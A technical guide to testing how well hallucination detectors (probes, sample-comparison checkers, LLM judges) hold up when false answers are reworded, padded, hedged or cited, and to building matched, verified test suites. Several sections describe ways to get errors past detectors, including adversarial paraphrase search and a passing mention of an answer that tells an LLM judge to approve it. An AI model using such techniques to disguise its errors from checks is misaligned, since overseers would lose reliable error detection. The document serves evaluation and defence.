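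Haller and colleagues then plotted the AUROC for each altered version of a dataset against its average perplexity and fitted a straight line. A steeper downward slope means the signal weakens faster as the text becomes stranger. For the small neural network probe on Llama 3.1 8B, the slope was −0.43 on the plain statements and −1.76 on MMLU, a set of exam questions. On Llama 3.1 70B, the slope for the plain statements was −1.53, so the larger model did not make this probe more robust. The paper calls the slopes standardised, but a slope with both variables standardised cannot go below −1, so it is safer to treat them as a rough ranking than as amounts of AUROC lost.

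The two Gemma 3 models had slopes close to zero in most tests. That could mean the signal is stable, but a probe that performs poorly from the start also has little room to get worse. Haller and colleagues left the smallest Llama model out of their comparison of model sizes because its AUROC was already only 0.59 on unaltered statements.

Even on the MMLU questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly, the AUROC fell about as fast, though it was higher overall.

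Translation reduced the AUROC noticeably but left perplexity about the same, so perplexity doesn't explain the drop. This may be the most relevant result for a tester, because a translation, like a good paraphrase, is fluent and changes nearly every word. But the result also depends on how well the model handles French and Spanish, so translation is an imperfect substitute for paraphrasing.

Haller and colleagues also tested negation, which, unlike rewording, reverses a statement's truth value. A detector should change its verdict when "The city is in France" becomes "The city is not in France". Negation lowered the AUROC of P(True) but didn't affect the AUROC of either probe.

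The researchers got that result by training a new probe on each altered dataset, so they measured whether true and false statements remained separable, not whether an existing probe still worked. They cite earlier research in which a probe trained on ordinary statements failed on negated ones. Negated truths and negated falsehoods can apparently still be separated by their activations, but not with the old probe's weights. A company would normally keep using the same probe, so it should expect losses at least as large as those Haller and colleagues found.

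### Answers with a new opening phrase

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *The Confidence Manifold*. They trained a probe on original answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and tested it on reworded answers to questions left out of training. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.926 with the model Qwen2-7B.

Cho and colleagues describe this as a 7.2% drop from 0.998. But 0.998 is the probe's score on its own training examples, so the comparison mixes the effect of new wording with the effect of new questions. Elsewhere in the study, the same model's AUROC on original answers to unseen questions is about 0.90 to 0.94, depending on the set-up, so the rewording had little or no measurable effect.

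The rewording was also mild. Cho and colleagues only added a fixed phrase before the answer, such as "To be precise" or "Simply put". Their probe uses the activations at the last token, which stays the same, but those activations can still reflect the added phrase.

The two studies are compatible because Haller and colleagues made large, often unnatural changes, while Cho and colleagues made a small, fluent one. Both results fit the idea that a probe works on familiar text but becomes less reliable the more the text changes. Neither study tested an ordinary paraphrase that rewrites the whole answer in natural English. Haller and colleagues say such paraphrases would be more realistic but are hard to produce automatically without changing the meaning.

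### Reworded questions

*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) appears to offer much stronger evidence that paraphrasing makes probes fail. Zolfaghari trained two versions of each of five models, one on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong ones. A linear probe told the two versions' activations apart with an AUROC of at least 0.9997. On 106 paraphrased questions, the AUROC was only 0.52 to 0.59, whether the paraphrase replaced words, changed the sentence structure or came from translating the question into another language and back.

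Paraphrasing may not have caused this drop. Zolfaghari gives no result for the same 106 questions in their original wording, and notes that the models in this experiment may have been trained with different settings from those in the main one, because the original computing environment was lost. The same kind of probe scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on MMLU, where both the questions and the subjects were new. It would be odd for a probe to work on entirely new questions but fail on reworded familiar ones. A difference between the two sets of models could explain the results just as well.

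It's also unclear whether the probe detected falsehood at all. Zolfaghari trained pairs of models on random data unrelated to honesty, and a probe could tell the models in each pair apart too, with an AUROC of about 0.99 to 1.00. The main probe may therefore have partly detected which model it was applied to. The paraphrases also reworded the question, which is a different test from rewording the answer.

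### The same answer under a different prompt

A probe's score can depend on the text before an answer, even when the answer's wording is unchanged. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 answers from three models. Half were correct answers given in the models' normal assistant role, and the rest were false answers given in roles such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. These falsehoods differ from typical hallucinations because the models could give the right answer in their normal role.

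The researchers tested eight probes from earlier work. First they scored each answer under the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could succeed just by recognising the role-play prompt. Then they placed the correct answers under the role-play prompt as well.

They also built three tests in which truth conflicted with something else a probe might have learned to detect. In the likelihood test, earlier examples in the prompt made the false answer more probable than the true one. In the persona test, the character in the prompt privately held the false belief. In the compliance test, only the wrong answer followed the formatting instructions. For example, when asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the model gave either "(13)" or "[11]".

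The table shows the AUROC for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B:

| What the probe's training compared | Own prompts | Shared role-play prompt | Likelihood | Persona | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to one prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
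| True and false facts in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| The researchers' new mix of facts | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The first two columns of results use the same false answers with the same prompts, so the scores for those answers can't have changed. The whole drop must come from correct answers getting higher lie scores under the role-play prompt, which would cause false alarms at a fixed threshold.

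The likelihood test is the most relevant to rewording. An unusual paraphrase makes an answer less probable, so a probe that partly measures likelihood could respond to a change in phrasing as if it were a change in truth. Some probes passed this test and others failed, which suggests that the problem depends on the training data.

For their new probe, von Klinski and colleagues added training examples in which the prompt ordered the model to answer incorrectly. This separated truth from both likelihood and compliance during training. The researchers acknowledge that the probe's perfect scores on the three special tests are unsurprising, because they designed the training data with those tests in mind. Its score of 0.976 under the shared role-play prompt is better evidence, and in the same persona tests on two Gemma models it never fell below 0.900. There may still be other confounders, since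 the "Did you lie?" probe on Gemma 4 passed all three special tests almost perfectly but scored only 0.171 under the shared prompt.

### New datasets and the model's own answers

Probes often fail on datasets they weren't trained on. When Cho and colleagues trained probes on TruthfulQA alone and tested them on three other question sets, the average AUROC was between 0.39 and 0.66, depending on the model. On a fourth set, HaluEval, it was 0.18 to 0.47, which is below chance, so the probes tended to rank true and false answers the wrong way round. Probes trained on HaluEval itself reached about 0.98 or higher. The activations contain a usable signal for each dataset, but its direction differs between datasets.

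Training on several datasets at once raised the average on the three question sets to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five instruction-tuned models, but it barely helped the older GPT-2 models.

Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found a shortcut that makes internal-signal detectors look better than they are. RAGTruth combines question answering, summarisation and a task that turns structured data into text. Llama 2 7B hallucinated in 86% of its data-to-text answers and about half of its other answers. A rule that flagged every data-to-text answer and nothing else had an AUROC of 0.712, while ReDeEP, a leading detector, had 0.733. A probe could identify the data-to-text prompts perfectly from the model's activations, so detectors can easily learn to recognise the task instead of the errors.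 This shortcut may inflate any score that pools all three RAGTruth tasks.

Dubanowska and colleagues then used SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, to test five internal-signal detectors that had been trained or tuned on RAGTruth. The detectors' AUROCs fell from 0.70–0.80 to 0.48–0.55. These experiments changed the topic, format and wording together, so they don't isolate the effect of paraphrase. They do show that a high score on familiar data is weak evidence that a probe detects whether an answer is true.

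A probe's performance also depends on who wrote the text. Researchers often train probes on answers from a dataset, which the model reads but doesn't generate. In a multiple-choice test with Qwen2-7B, Cho and colleagues' detector scored 0.957 on supplied answers but 0.688 on the model's own. Altered answers are also supplied text, because the model has to read them to produce activations. Results on them may therefore overstate how well a probe would work on answers as the model generates them.

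These limits apply to ordinary models, and a model can also be altered so that its internal signals no longer reveal its errors.

### Comparing an answer with new samples

Only some resampling detectors look at the delivered answer. SelfCheckGPT (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) does so by sampling *N* more answers to the same question and checking whether they contradict the delivered one.

One version uses a natural language inference (NLI) model, which judges whether one text supports or contradicts another. For sentence *r*ᵢ and sample *S*ⁿ, let *z*ₑ and *z*𝒸 be the NLI model's raw scores for support and contradiction. The probability of contradiction is

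*P*(*r*ᵢ, *S*ⁿ) = exp(*z*𝒸) / (exp(*z*ₑ) + exp(*z*𝒸)).

The score for the sentence is the average over the samples:

*s*(*i*) = (1/*N*) Σₙ *P*(*r*ᵢ, *S*ⁿ).

Li and colleagues use the highest sentence score as the score for the whole answer. Suppose an answer has two sentences and the detector draws five samples. The first sentence gets contradiction probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.05, an average of 0.07. The second gets 0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.7, an average of 0.68. The answer's score is therefore 0.68. Adding true sentences that the samples support would not lower it.

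Other techniques could still get errors past the NLI model. It is itself a classifier trained on pairs of texts, so it may react to surface cues in the delivered answer, as trained checkers do. Vague wording could also hide an error. Suppose someone was born in 1948 and five samples give 1957, 1959, 1961, 1962 and 1963. "Born in 1961" contradicts four of the samples, but "born around 1960" may contradict none, although it is still wrong.

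The formula also leaves out the NLI model's third possible label, that a sample neither supports nor contradicts the sentence. If the samples never mention a detail, the score depends on whether support or contradiction is more probable under the model, even though neither label fits. An invented detail may therefore get a high or a low score for no good reason.

### Measuring only the model's uncertainty

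Semantic entropy measures only how much the sampled answers differ in meaning, so it cannot detect an error that a later editing step adds to the final answer.

This can produce misleading test results. Suppose a tester makes a faithful and a hallucinated version of each of 100 answers, and the detector uses the same samples for both. Each pair gets identical scores, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5. The scores also stay the same under every paraphrase, hedge and change of style. A table of score changes would therefore make the detector look perfectly robust, even though it doesn't use the altered text at all.

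Rewording also causes problems for detectors that use token probabilities. Probabilities saved when the model wrote the answer don't reflect later edits, and those recomputed from the edited answer depend directly on its wording. Li and colleagues include perplexity among their hallucination detectors, while Haller and colleagues used it to measure how unusual a text is. An awkward but faithful paraphrase can raise perplexity and cause a false alarm, and a smoother version of an error can lower it.

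Li and colleagues found that, on unedited answers, comparing the answer with samples worked somewhat better than semantic entropy. On Llama 3.1 8B, the NLI version of SelfCheckGPT had an average AUROC of 0.74 across their question-answering datasets, against 0.63 for semantic entropy. On Qwen3-14B, the averages were 0.63 and 0.59.

Both methods miss errors that the model repeats consistently. If every sample gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, the samples agree with the delivered answer and with one another. The following table shows the scores to expect in four simple cases:

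| Case | Answer compared with samples | Uncertainty only |
|---|---|---|
| The model is unsure and invents a detail | High | High |
| The model's answers are consistently right, but an editor adds an error | High | Low: the error gets through |
| The model makes the same error every time | Low: the error gets through | Low: the error gets through |
| The model makes the same error every time, but an editor corrects it | High: a false alarm | Low |

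TruthfulQA targets misconceptions that models often state confidently, so Cho and colleagues' results on it show how serious repeated errors can be. Across four models, semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.60. Probes had 0.80 to 0.94, since their training labels mark which answers are wrong even if the model always gives them. Probes had this advantage on supplied answers and after training on the same dataset, the conditions under which they do best.

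## Building a test suite organised by technique

Rewording techniques affect detectors in different ways. Padding raises the support scores of checkers that average over sentences, hedging makes some LLM judges reject correct answers, and unusual phrasing weakens probes. A single pooled score hides these differences, so a test suite should record how each example is worded as well as the error it contains.

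### Two labels for every example

Each example gets one label for its error type and one for its technique, and together the labels form a grid. Suppose a source reports that Dr Osei led a trial that enrolled 240 patients and ended in May. Part of the grid could look like this:

| Error type | No technique | Paraphrase | Hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | The trial enrolled 420 patients. | The researchers recruited 420 patients for the trial. | It appears that the trial enrolled 420 patients. |
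| Wrong name | Dr Lund led the trial. | Dr Lund was in charge of the trial. | It appears that Dr Lund led the trial. |
| Wrong date | The trial ended in July. | The trial finished in July. | It appears that the trial ended in July. |

Each row shows how wording affects the detection of one type of error, and each column compares error types under one technique.

Every technique needs the same mix of error types. Suppose a detector catches 90% of wrong numbers and 60% of invented sources, whatever the wording. If wrong numbers make up 80% of the paraphrased examples but only 20% of the hedged ones, and invented sources make up the rest, the detector will catch 84% of the paraphrased examples and 66% of the hedged ones. Hedging would seem to lower detection by 18 percentage points, even though it has no effect. The simplest way to keep the mix the same is to apply every technique to the same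 set of errors.

Some older datasets fill only one column of the grid. *The Two Sides of the Coin* (2024) describes a detection task where each item has a source sentence and two paraphrases of it, one of them hallucinated. A label marks the error as an addition, a wrong name or a wrong number. With such a dataset, testers can compare error types in paraphrases, but they can't tell whether paraphrasing made the errors harder to catch.

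Broad error types may need to be split into narrower ones. Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, sorted 234 corrections from the Japanese newspaper Nikkei. They found 79 number errors: 29 wrong values, 24 wrong dates, 15 errors of scale (such as two tons for 20,000 tons) and 11 wrong units or periods. When they tested GPT-5.4 on artificial errors of these types, it did relatively well on scale and units, probably because such mistakes often produce absurd values. If a trial had 240 patients, a detector might reject "240 million patients" without reading the source, but "420 patients" is as plausible as the true figure. If one row of results combines absurd and plausible errors, its detection rate will depend on how many are absurd.

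### Seven groups of techniques

The following groups cover the main ways of changing an answer's presentation. Each example contains the same error.

| Group | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | The vocabulary | The researchers recruited 420 patients for the trial. |
| Sentence restructuring | The order or grammar | The patients enrolled in the trial numbered 420. |
| Tone | The confidence or mood | It appears that the trial enrolled 420 patients. |
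| Padding with true material | The amount of correct text around the error | The trial, which Dr Osei led, enrolled 420 patients. |
| Form of numbers or negation | How the sentence expresses a quantity or a fact | The trial enrolled no more and no fewer than four hundred and twenty patients. |
| Formatting and characters | Layout, punctuation or spelling | • Patients enrolled: 420 |
| Added citation | The apparent authority | The trial enrolled 420 patients, according to the trial report. |

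Testers should label each example with its specific technique as well as its group. Hedging and confident wording both change the tone, but in EMBER they had very different effects on false alarms. An example that combines several techniques, like the number example above, needs its own label because testers can't tell from its result which change mattered.

The padding has to be true. If the source doesn't name Dr Osei, the padded sentence contains two errors, and a detector might flag it for the wrong one. Testers cannot fully avoid a similar problem with citations, because even a citation to a real report adds the false claim that the report gives the figure 420. They can at least avoid invented reports and, if the detector shows which words it flagged, record whether it flagged the number or the citation.

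*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) used a comparable scheme to test how well models solve school mathematics problems. Five of its seven perturbation families (paraphrase, typing errors, formatting, irrelevant sentences and extra background) have counterparts here. A sixth adds conflicting instructions, such as a demand to ignore the problem. An answer containing an instruction for an LLM judge to approve it is a real threat, but it targets the judge's instructions instead of rewording the error, so it belongs in a separate test.

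### One case in four versions

A detector may flag an altered answer because of the error or because of the new wording. To distinguish these, a tester needs a two-sided test, which applies each technique to faithful answers as well as hallucinated ones. Each case then has four matched versions:

| | Original | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| False | The trial enrolled 420 patients. | The researchers recruited 420 patients for the trial. |
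| Faithful | The trial enrolled 240 patients. | The researchers recruited 240 patients for the trial. |

Comparing the two false versions shows whether paraphrasing hides the error, and comparing the two faithful ones shows whether it causes false alarms. If the detector flags both paraphrases, it may be reacting to the phrase "recruited for the trial". Only the number differs between the rows, so length and style can't explain a difference in their scores.

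Writing the faithful version first and then changing the number is usually safer than asking a model to paraphrase each version separately, because separate paraphrases may differ in more than the number.

Careless hedging can make a false answer arguably true, which makes its label in the test set unreliable. Suppose the source gives a trial's enrolment as 240, and someone changes the false answer to "The trial enrolled up to 420 patients." This is misleading, but 240 is within that limit, so a detector that passes the sentence may be right, yet the suite would record a miss. "The trial enrolled several hundred patients" is worse because it drops the number altogether. "It appears that the trial enrolled 420 patients" is safer because it still gives the wrong number.

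Hedging can also change the meaning of the faithful version. "The trial may have enrolled 240 patients" expresses a doubt that the source doesn't contain. Whether that makes the answer unfaithful depends on the definition, so the labelling instructions need a rule for it. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) provides labelling rules for 4,000 questions and answers in Arabic. Under these rules, equivalent wording and the same date in a different calendar are not errors, but an answer that reaches the right conclusion with an incorrect quotation or date counts as hallucinated. A suite with padding and added citations especially needs the last rule, because those techniques put new material around the main claim.

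### Checking that the error survives

An altered version becomes a verified example once someone has confirmed that it still contains the intended error. The check has three parts:

1. The source still contradicts or fails to support the false version, for the same reason as before.
2. Nothing else has changed. There are no new errors, and no other claims have disappeared, except where the technique requires an addition.
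3. The source still supports everything in the faithful version.

An NLI model can do some of this checking. For most families, Golsefid requires the altered text to imply the original, and it also uses an LLM judge. The implication check catches the careless hedge, since "up to 420" doesn't imply "420". It misses additions, because "The trial enrolled 420 patients, all of them women" still implies the original sentence. Checking whether the original implies the altered text catches the addition.

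For rewording, restructuring and changes of format, a tester can require the original and altered answers to imply each other. A padded answer should imply the original, but the original should not imply the padded answer, and somebody should compare the added words with the source. A hedged answer is expected to fail the test of implying the original, because "It appears that the trial enrolled 420 patients" doesn't strictly imply that it did. People need to check hedged answers by hand.

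The checking program should also differ from the detector under test. If the same NLI model serves as both, it will discard altered versions that it misclassifies, including some on which it would have failed the test. Reviewers shouldn't see the detector's scores, or they may be stricter with examples that it missed.

Even simple edits sometimes fail to produce a usable test passage. Iwamoto and colleagues made 1,100 passages by replacing words or numbers in news articles. When they read the passages, they found that 30 contained no factual error and another 75 were detectable from bad grammar or from the replacement alone. An LLM filter had already removed about 20% of the generated replacements for names and antonyms. They had also dropped synonym replacement because it often failed to make the text false.

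Failed edits can look like weaknesses in the detector. Let *d* be the detection rate on genuine errors, *f* the false-alarm rate, and *s* the share of supposedly false versions that are no longer false. The detection rate that the tester measures is

(1 − *s*)*d* + *sf*.

The detector in the first worked example has *d* = 85% and *f* = 5%. If hedging removes the error from 20% of the examples, the measured rate is 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 5% = 69%. Hedging would appear to reduce detection by 16 points, even though the detector catches hedged errors as often as plain ones.

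When one of the four versions fails a check, the tester should repair it or discard the whole set for that technique. The published suite should include the number of sets attempted, repaired and discarded for each technique, with the reasons. If these counts show that 40% of the hedged sets were discarded but only 5% of the paraphrased ones, the remaining sets cover different questions, and the hedged ones may be easier. Testers can remove this difference by comparing techniques only on questions whose sets were kept for every technique.

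### Several votes on each label

Human reviewers also make mistakes, particularly when the source is long. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRIVIA+, a benchmark of 3,224 answers based on source documents of up to 94,000 characters. People labelled each sentence as supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary, and each example received up to six sets of labels.

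Repeated votes help if the reviewers make different mistakes. If each reviewer is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time and a majority of five about 94%. But if "up to 420" misleads most people in the same way, more votes will only confirm the wrong label, so it is worth reading the examples reviewers disagree on and updating the written rules before collecting more votes.

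Chen and colleagues found that errors in the labels used to train detectors hurt detection significantly when the errors depended on the example rather than being random. The distinction also matters in a test, where random label errors affect every technique about equally, but errors concentrated in one technique create a false difference between techniques. Testers should report how often reviewers disagreed for each technique, not just for the suite as a whole.

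A suite of altered answers is easier to review than TRIVIA+ because the tester knows where the error is. Reviewers can start with the relevant passage and then check any added words, rather than search 94,000 characters for an unknown mistake.

### Tests that a detector can pass without detecting errors

If a tester hedges every false answer with "it appears" and leaves the faithful ones unhedged, a program that only searches for that phrase would get a perfect score. Real datasets contain similar but less obvious clues.

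In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) examined this problem with 22 detection methods, 12 models and six datasets. Llama 3.3 70B was the only model with which they ran all 22 methods. In four of the datasets, the prompt contained both the correct answer and the hallucinated one, so a method could respond to differences between the two texts without assessing whether either was true.

As a control, the researchers used a score based only on the similarity of the answers' words, with more weight on rare words and nothing from inside the model. Its AUROC was 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on a legal dataset, 0.71 on the medical dataset MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. Their own probe, DRIFT, scored 0.96 on HaluEval, but 0.62 when the model generated its own answers instead.

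That drop probably has two causes. The new set-up removed the leaked answers, but it also replaced artificial errors with ones the model made itself, which may be harder to detect. The control has problems too. The published formula gives one similarity for each *pair* of answers, so it is unclear how the two answers got separate scores. On HaluBench, which supposedly had no leaked answers, the control scored 0.77 in the results table but about 0.50 in a diagram.

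Hussain and Kantarcioglu also conclude that no method works on RAGTruth and report that every AUROC is between 0.43 and 0.57, but their table includes 0.78 and 0.39, and they used only 500 RAGTruth answers. Rathmayr and colleagues' probe did far better on RAGTruth, though its score may benefit from the differences between tasks that Dubanowska and colleagues found. The HaluEval result is more convincing. If word similarity alone gives 0.98, a high score on that dataset is no evidence that a detector can recognise errors.

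Anyone building a suite should therefore run some deliberately crude baselines on it:

- **Length:** score each answer by its number of words.
- **Similarity to the source:** score each answer by the share of its words that don't appear in the source.
- **Answer text alone:** train a simple word-counting classifier on some of the answers, without their sources, and test it on the rest.

Each baseline should have an AUROC for every technique and another for the whole suite. A value near 0.5 is reassuring. A value far above or below 0.5 means that a clue separates the false answers from the faithful ones. Low values matter too because a detector can learn to reverse a signal. Hussain and Kantarcioglu marked a result as suspect if it was within 0.05 of their control's AUROC. Such a match is a useful warning but not proof, because two methods can reach the same score in different ways.

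In the trial example, matching gives the length baseline an AUROC of exactly 0.5, because "420" and "240" are both one word. The similarity baseline would still do well, because 240 appears in the source and 420 doesn't. Checking whether a number appears in the source is a legitimate way to catch some errors, but a suite made only of such cases would overstate its value. Including sources that contain both numbers, such as "Of the 420 people screened, the trial enrolled 240," fixes this, because the detector then has to identify what each number refers to.

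The detector must also score the four versions separately, because putting two in one prompt would recreate the leak that Hussain and Kantarcioglu found.

### Natural and artificial errors

Changing 240 to 420 by hand produces an artificial error. Chen and colleagues give two reasons to distrust the labels when a model creates such errors on request: it may fail to insert one, and the supposedly correct answers may contain hallucinations of their own. Artificial errors also tend to be easier to find. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DetailVerifyBench*, compared both kinds in long descriptions of images, and two other studies made similar comparisons on text:

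| Study | What the F1 score measures | Artificial errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | A fine-tuned checker's verdicts on answers | 99.6% | 66–69% |
| Wang and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro's marking of wrong words in image descriptions | 64% | 10% |
| Iwamoto and colleagues | GPT-5.4's marking of wrong words in news articles | 52.0% | 16.9% |

In Iwamoto and colleagues' study, "natural" errors are ones that journalists made and later corrected. F1 depends on how common errors are as well as how hard they are to detect, so these gaps don't come only from difficulty. Still, all three are large and in the same direction.

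The best starting point is therefore a natural error that people have already confirmed. The tester then applies each technique to it. The faithful counterpart is the same answer with the smallest possible correction. Natural errors are spread unevenly across types, though. Wang and colleagues found only eight about the scene and one about the camera, and had to insert more to test those types. A third label shows readers whether each error is natural or inserted.

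The way testers find natural errors can also bias a suite. To collect more hallucinations for TRIVIA+, Chen and colleagues selected questions on which one model's answer had very little word overlap with the reference answer. This saved annotators' time without changing any answers, but it probably favoured answers with unusual wording. A suite meant to measure the effect of wording should use a random sample, or at least report the selection rule.

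Artificial errors can still be good enough to compare detectors. Wang and colleagues ranked their models by F1 on each kind of error, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.86. An artificial suite may therefore identify the better of two detectors while greatly overstating the share of errors either would catch in use.

### Types and grades in existing suites

Most earlier suites organise examples by error type or difficulty, not by technique. FRANK, a 2021 collection of machine-written summaries, sorts errors by what is wrong, such as the person or the event. AdvFact, from the same year, applies predefined edits such as changing numbers or replacing names, which mostly create errors instead of disguising them. CheckList (2020) is closer to a test of techniques because, according to Golsefid, it includes tests that make harmless changes and check whether a model's prediction stays the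 same.

RAGTruth's main division, between conflicts with the source and baseless information, fits into the error-type label. "420 patients" conflicts with the source, while "420 patients, mostly women" also includes baseless information if the source doesn't give the patients' sex. RAGTruth's second division, between evident and subtle errors, is less useful here for the reason Belikova and Rykov gave.

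Grades of difficulty are hard to assign in advance. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, built a set called HaluReal by asking language models to insert obvious, moderate or subtle errors into factual texts. Obvious errors included unrelated names and large changes to numbers, while subtle ones included small shifts in dates and invented details. These are the averages for 14 models acting as detectors:

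| Intended grade | Average recall |
|---|---|
| Obvious | 87.5% |
| Moderate | 76.7% |
| Subtle | 81.6% |

Recall here is the detection rate, with half credit when a model answers "uncertain". The models had higher recall on errors graded subtle than on those graded moderate. One possible reason is the number of errors per text. The grade did not determine what share of names and numbers Qiu and colleagues changed, but for some subtle examples they also added false details to the already altered text. One published example changes five details about a song and then invents a claim about a magazine, which gives a detector six chances to notice an error.

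The intended grade is therefore no substitute for a measurement. Golsefid records a version's *measured* severity, whatever level the generator was supposed to produce. For most families, the measure is

severity = 1 − 2*M*/*T*,

where *M* is the number of matching characters in the original and altered texts and *T* is their combined length. "The trial enrolled 420 patients." has 32 characters, and adding "reportedly" before "enrolled" makes 43. All 32 original characters match, so the severity is 1 − 64/75, or about 0.15.

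The severity score measures how much the text changed, not how hard the error is to detect. Changing 240 to 420 in the same sentence gives a severity of only 0.03, although it makes a true statement false. The score is useful for checking that two sets of paraphrases change the text equally. To grade difficulty, a tester could measure how often a group of other detectors misses each example, since grading by the detector under test would be circular.

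### Fixed tests and searched tests

In a fixed suite, the tester chooses the altered versions without looking at any detector's response. In a searched test, a program generates versions, runs a detector on them and keeps the ones the detector misses. Sphynx, a 2024 code repository from the AI-testing company Haize Labs, is an early example of a searched test for hallucination detectors. It searches for reworded questions that lead a detector to the wrong verdict.

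DetailVerifyBench shows how such a search can work. One model inserts errors into an accurate image description. A second model, GPT-5.2, looks for them without seeing the image. The program removes every error that GPT-5.2 finds and tells the first model which ones were caught and why, so that it can try again. Wang and colleagues then gave the finished descriptions to GPT-5.2 and a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, and measured the share of wrong words that each marked:

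| Rounds of search | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 71% |
| 1 | 64% | 56% |
| 2 | 53% | 47% |
| 3 | 52% | 47% |

Two rounds of search produced nearly all of the effect. The errors also became harder to detect for Qwen, which took no part in the search, so the search had not only exploited weaknesses specific to GPT-5.2. The searched errors were still far easier to detect than natural ones, so even an adversarial test can be easier than detecting errors in real use.

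Searching for paraphrases that a detector misses lowers its measured detection rate, because the search keeps the failures. Suppose a detector flags each paraphrase of an error with 90% probability, independently of the others. If a program tries ten paraphrases of every error and keeps any that the detector misses, the detector will catch all ten for only 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of the errors. The 35% rate is correct for this search, but the rate to expect when editing software rewords each answer once is 90%.

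The searched rate is thus a lower bound on how often the targeted detector catches ordinary versions from the same pool. It is a poor measure of other detectors, because the program never searched for their weaknesses. It is also not the worst case, since a longer search might find more misses. In their tests of reworded questions, Yu and colleagues report the rate for one paraphrase separately from the worst-case rate. Detector tests should also report these rates separately, along with the number of attempts.

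Searching also makes verification more important, because a detector will pass a version that has lost its error. If 2 of every 100 paraphrases remove the error and the detector misses 5% of the other 98, it passes about five versions that contain the error and the two that don't. More than a quarter of the apparent successes are then the tester's mistakes. Yu and colleagues count a failure only if the new question means the same as the old one. For a reworded answer, reviewers should repeat all three checks on the versions that the search kept.

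A fixed suite is better for comparing detectors and tracking one detector over time, while a searched test is better for finding unknown weaknesses before an attacker does. Testers can add techniques discovered by a search to the fixed suite, provided they apply them to new cases and not only to the ones the detector missed.

### Holding out techniques and questions

Developers will use some of the examples to train a detector or choose its threshold. The rest must differ enough from those to show whether the detector generalises.

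All versions of a case should stay on the same side of this split. With seven techniques and the unaltered wording, each question has 16 versions, eight false and eight faithful. If a program assigned each version at random, 80% to training and 20% to testing, all 16 would end up together only 3% of the time. Otherwise, the detector could learn from a training version that 420 is wrong and then recognise the number in a test version. Questions about the same source document should stay together for the same reason.

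Bekhouche and colleagues confirmed that no combination of ID and question appeared in more than one part of their dataset, but that check would miss the same question under a different ID, or a reworded version of it. Assigning each whole source document to a single part before creating any altered versions is more reliable.

The test suite should also keep some whole techniques out of development. If a developer trains a detector on hedged answers and then tests it on other hedged answers, a good result may only mean that it has learned to ignore "it appears". Developers could use rewording, padding and formatting during development and reserve tone and added citations for the final test. The reserved techniques should come from different groups than the development ones, because a detector that has learned to ignore "it appears" will probably ignore "it seems" too. If one language model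 wrote all the paraphrases for development, using another for the final test helps reveal whether the detector has just learned the first model's style.

Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on artificial errors, which improved detection on texts that shared no examples with the training data. On datasets from other researchers, detection improved for Chinese text but got worse for English text and for records of AI agents' actions. Testing on new questions alone had not revealed that the models were learning patterns specific to one dataset.

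Once developers change the detector in response to its results on a reserved technique, that technique is no longer held out, and the suite needs a new one to replace it.

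## Measuring the detection rate for each technique

With a verified, matched suite, a tester can measure how much each technique lowers the detection rate. The procedure has four steps:

1. Set the threshold on unaltered faithful answers that are not in the test suite.
2. Freeze the threshold, along with the detector's version, prompt and settings.
3. Score every matched version separately, including the altered faithful answers.
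4. Count the flags over verified examples only.

### Setting and freezing the threshold

The tester first chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate, such as 5%, and then sets the threshold at the score that only 5% of a separate set of faithful answers exceed. These answers should resemble the ones in the test suite but come from different source documents. A threshold chosen on the test answers would fit the quirks of that sample and make the detector look better than it is.

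Setting a threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate takes many faithful answers. With 100, only five score above the threshold, and the detector's true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%. With 1,000, the range narrows to about 4% to 7%. Some LLM judges also return only a few different scores. If 3% of faithful answers get the top score and 9% get one of the top two, no threshold gives 5%, and the tester has to choose 3% or 9% and report the choice.

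A threshold may also fail on new material. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested a safeguard for AI agents that relies on text similarity. A threshold that raised no false alarms on 192 harmless replies flagged 7.8% of new harmless replies from one model and 35.9% from another. Both the request templates and the source formats had changed, so either could be responsible. In a matched suite, the unaltered faithful answers reveal this problem. If the detector flags 15% of them instead of 5%, the threshold doesn't suit the suite, regardless of the results on reworded answers.

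Every detection rate should be reported with the chosen false-alarm rate. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) gives detection rates of 66%, 69% and 88% for a hallucination detector on three question sets, at a false-alarm limit of 30%. Researchers who study AI-text detection often use a limit of 1%, and most hallucination detectors would catch far fewer errors at that limit.

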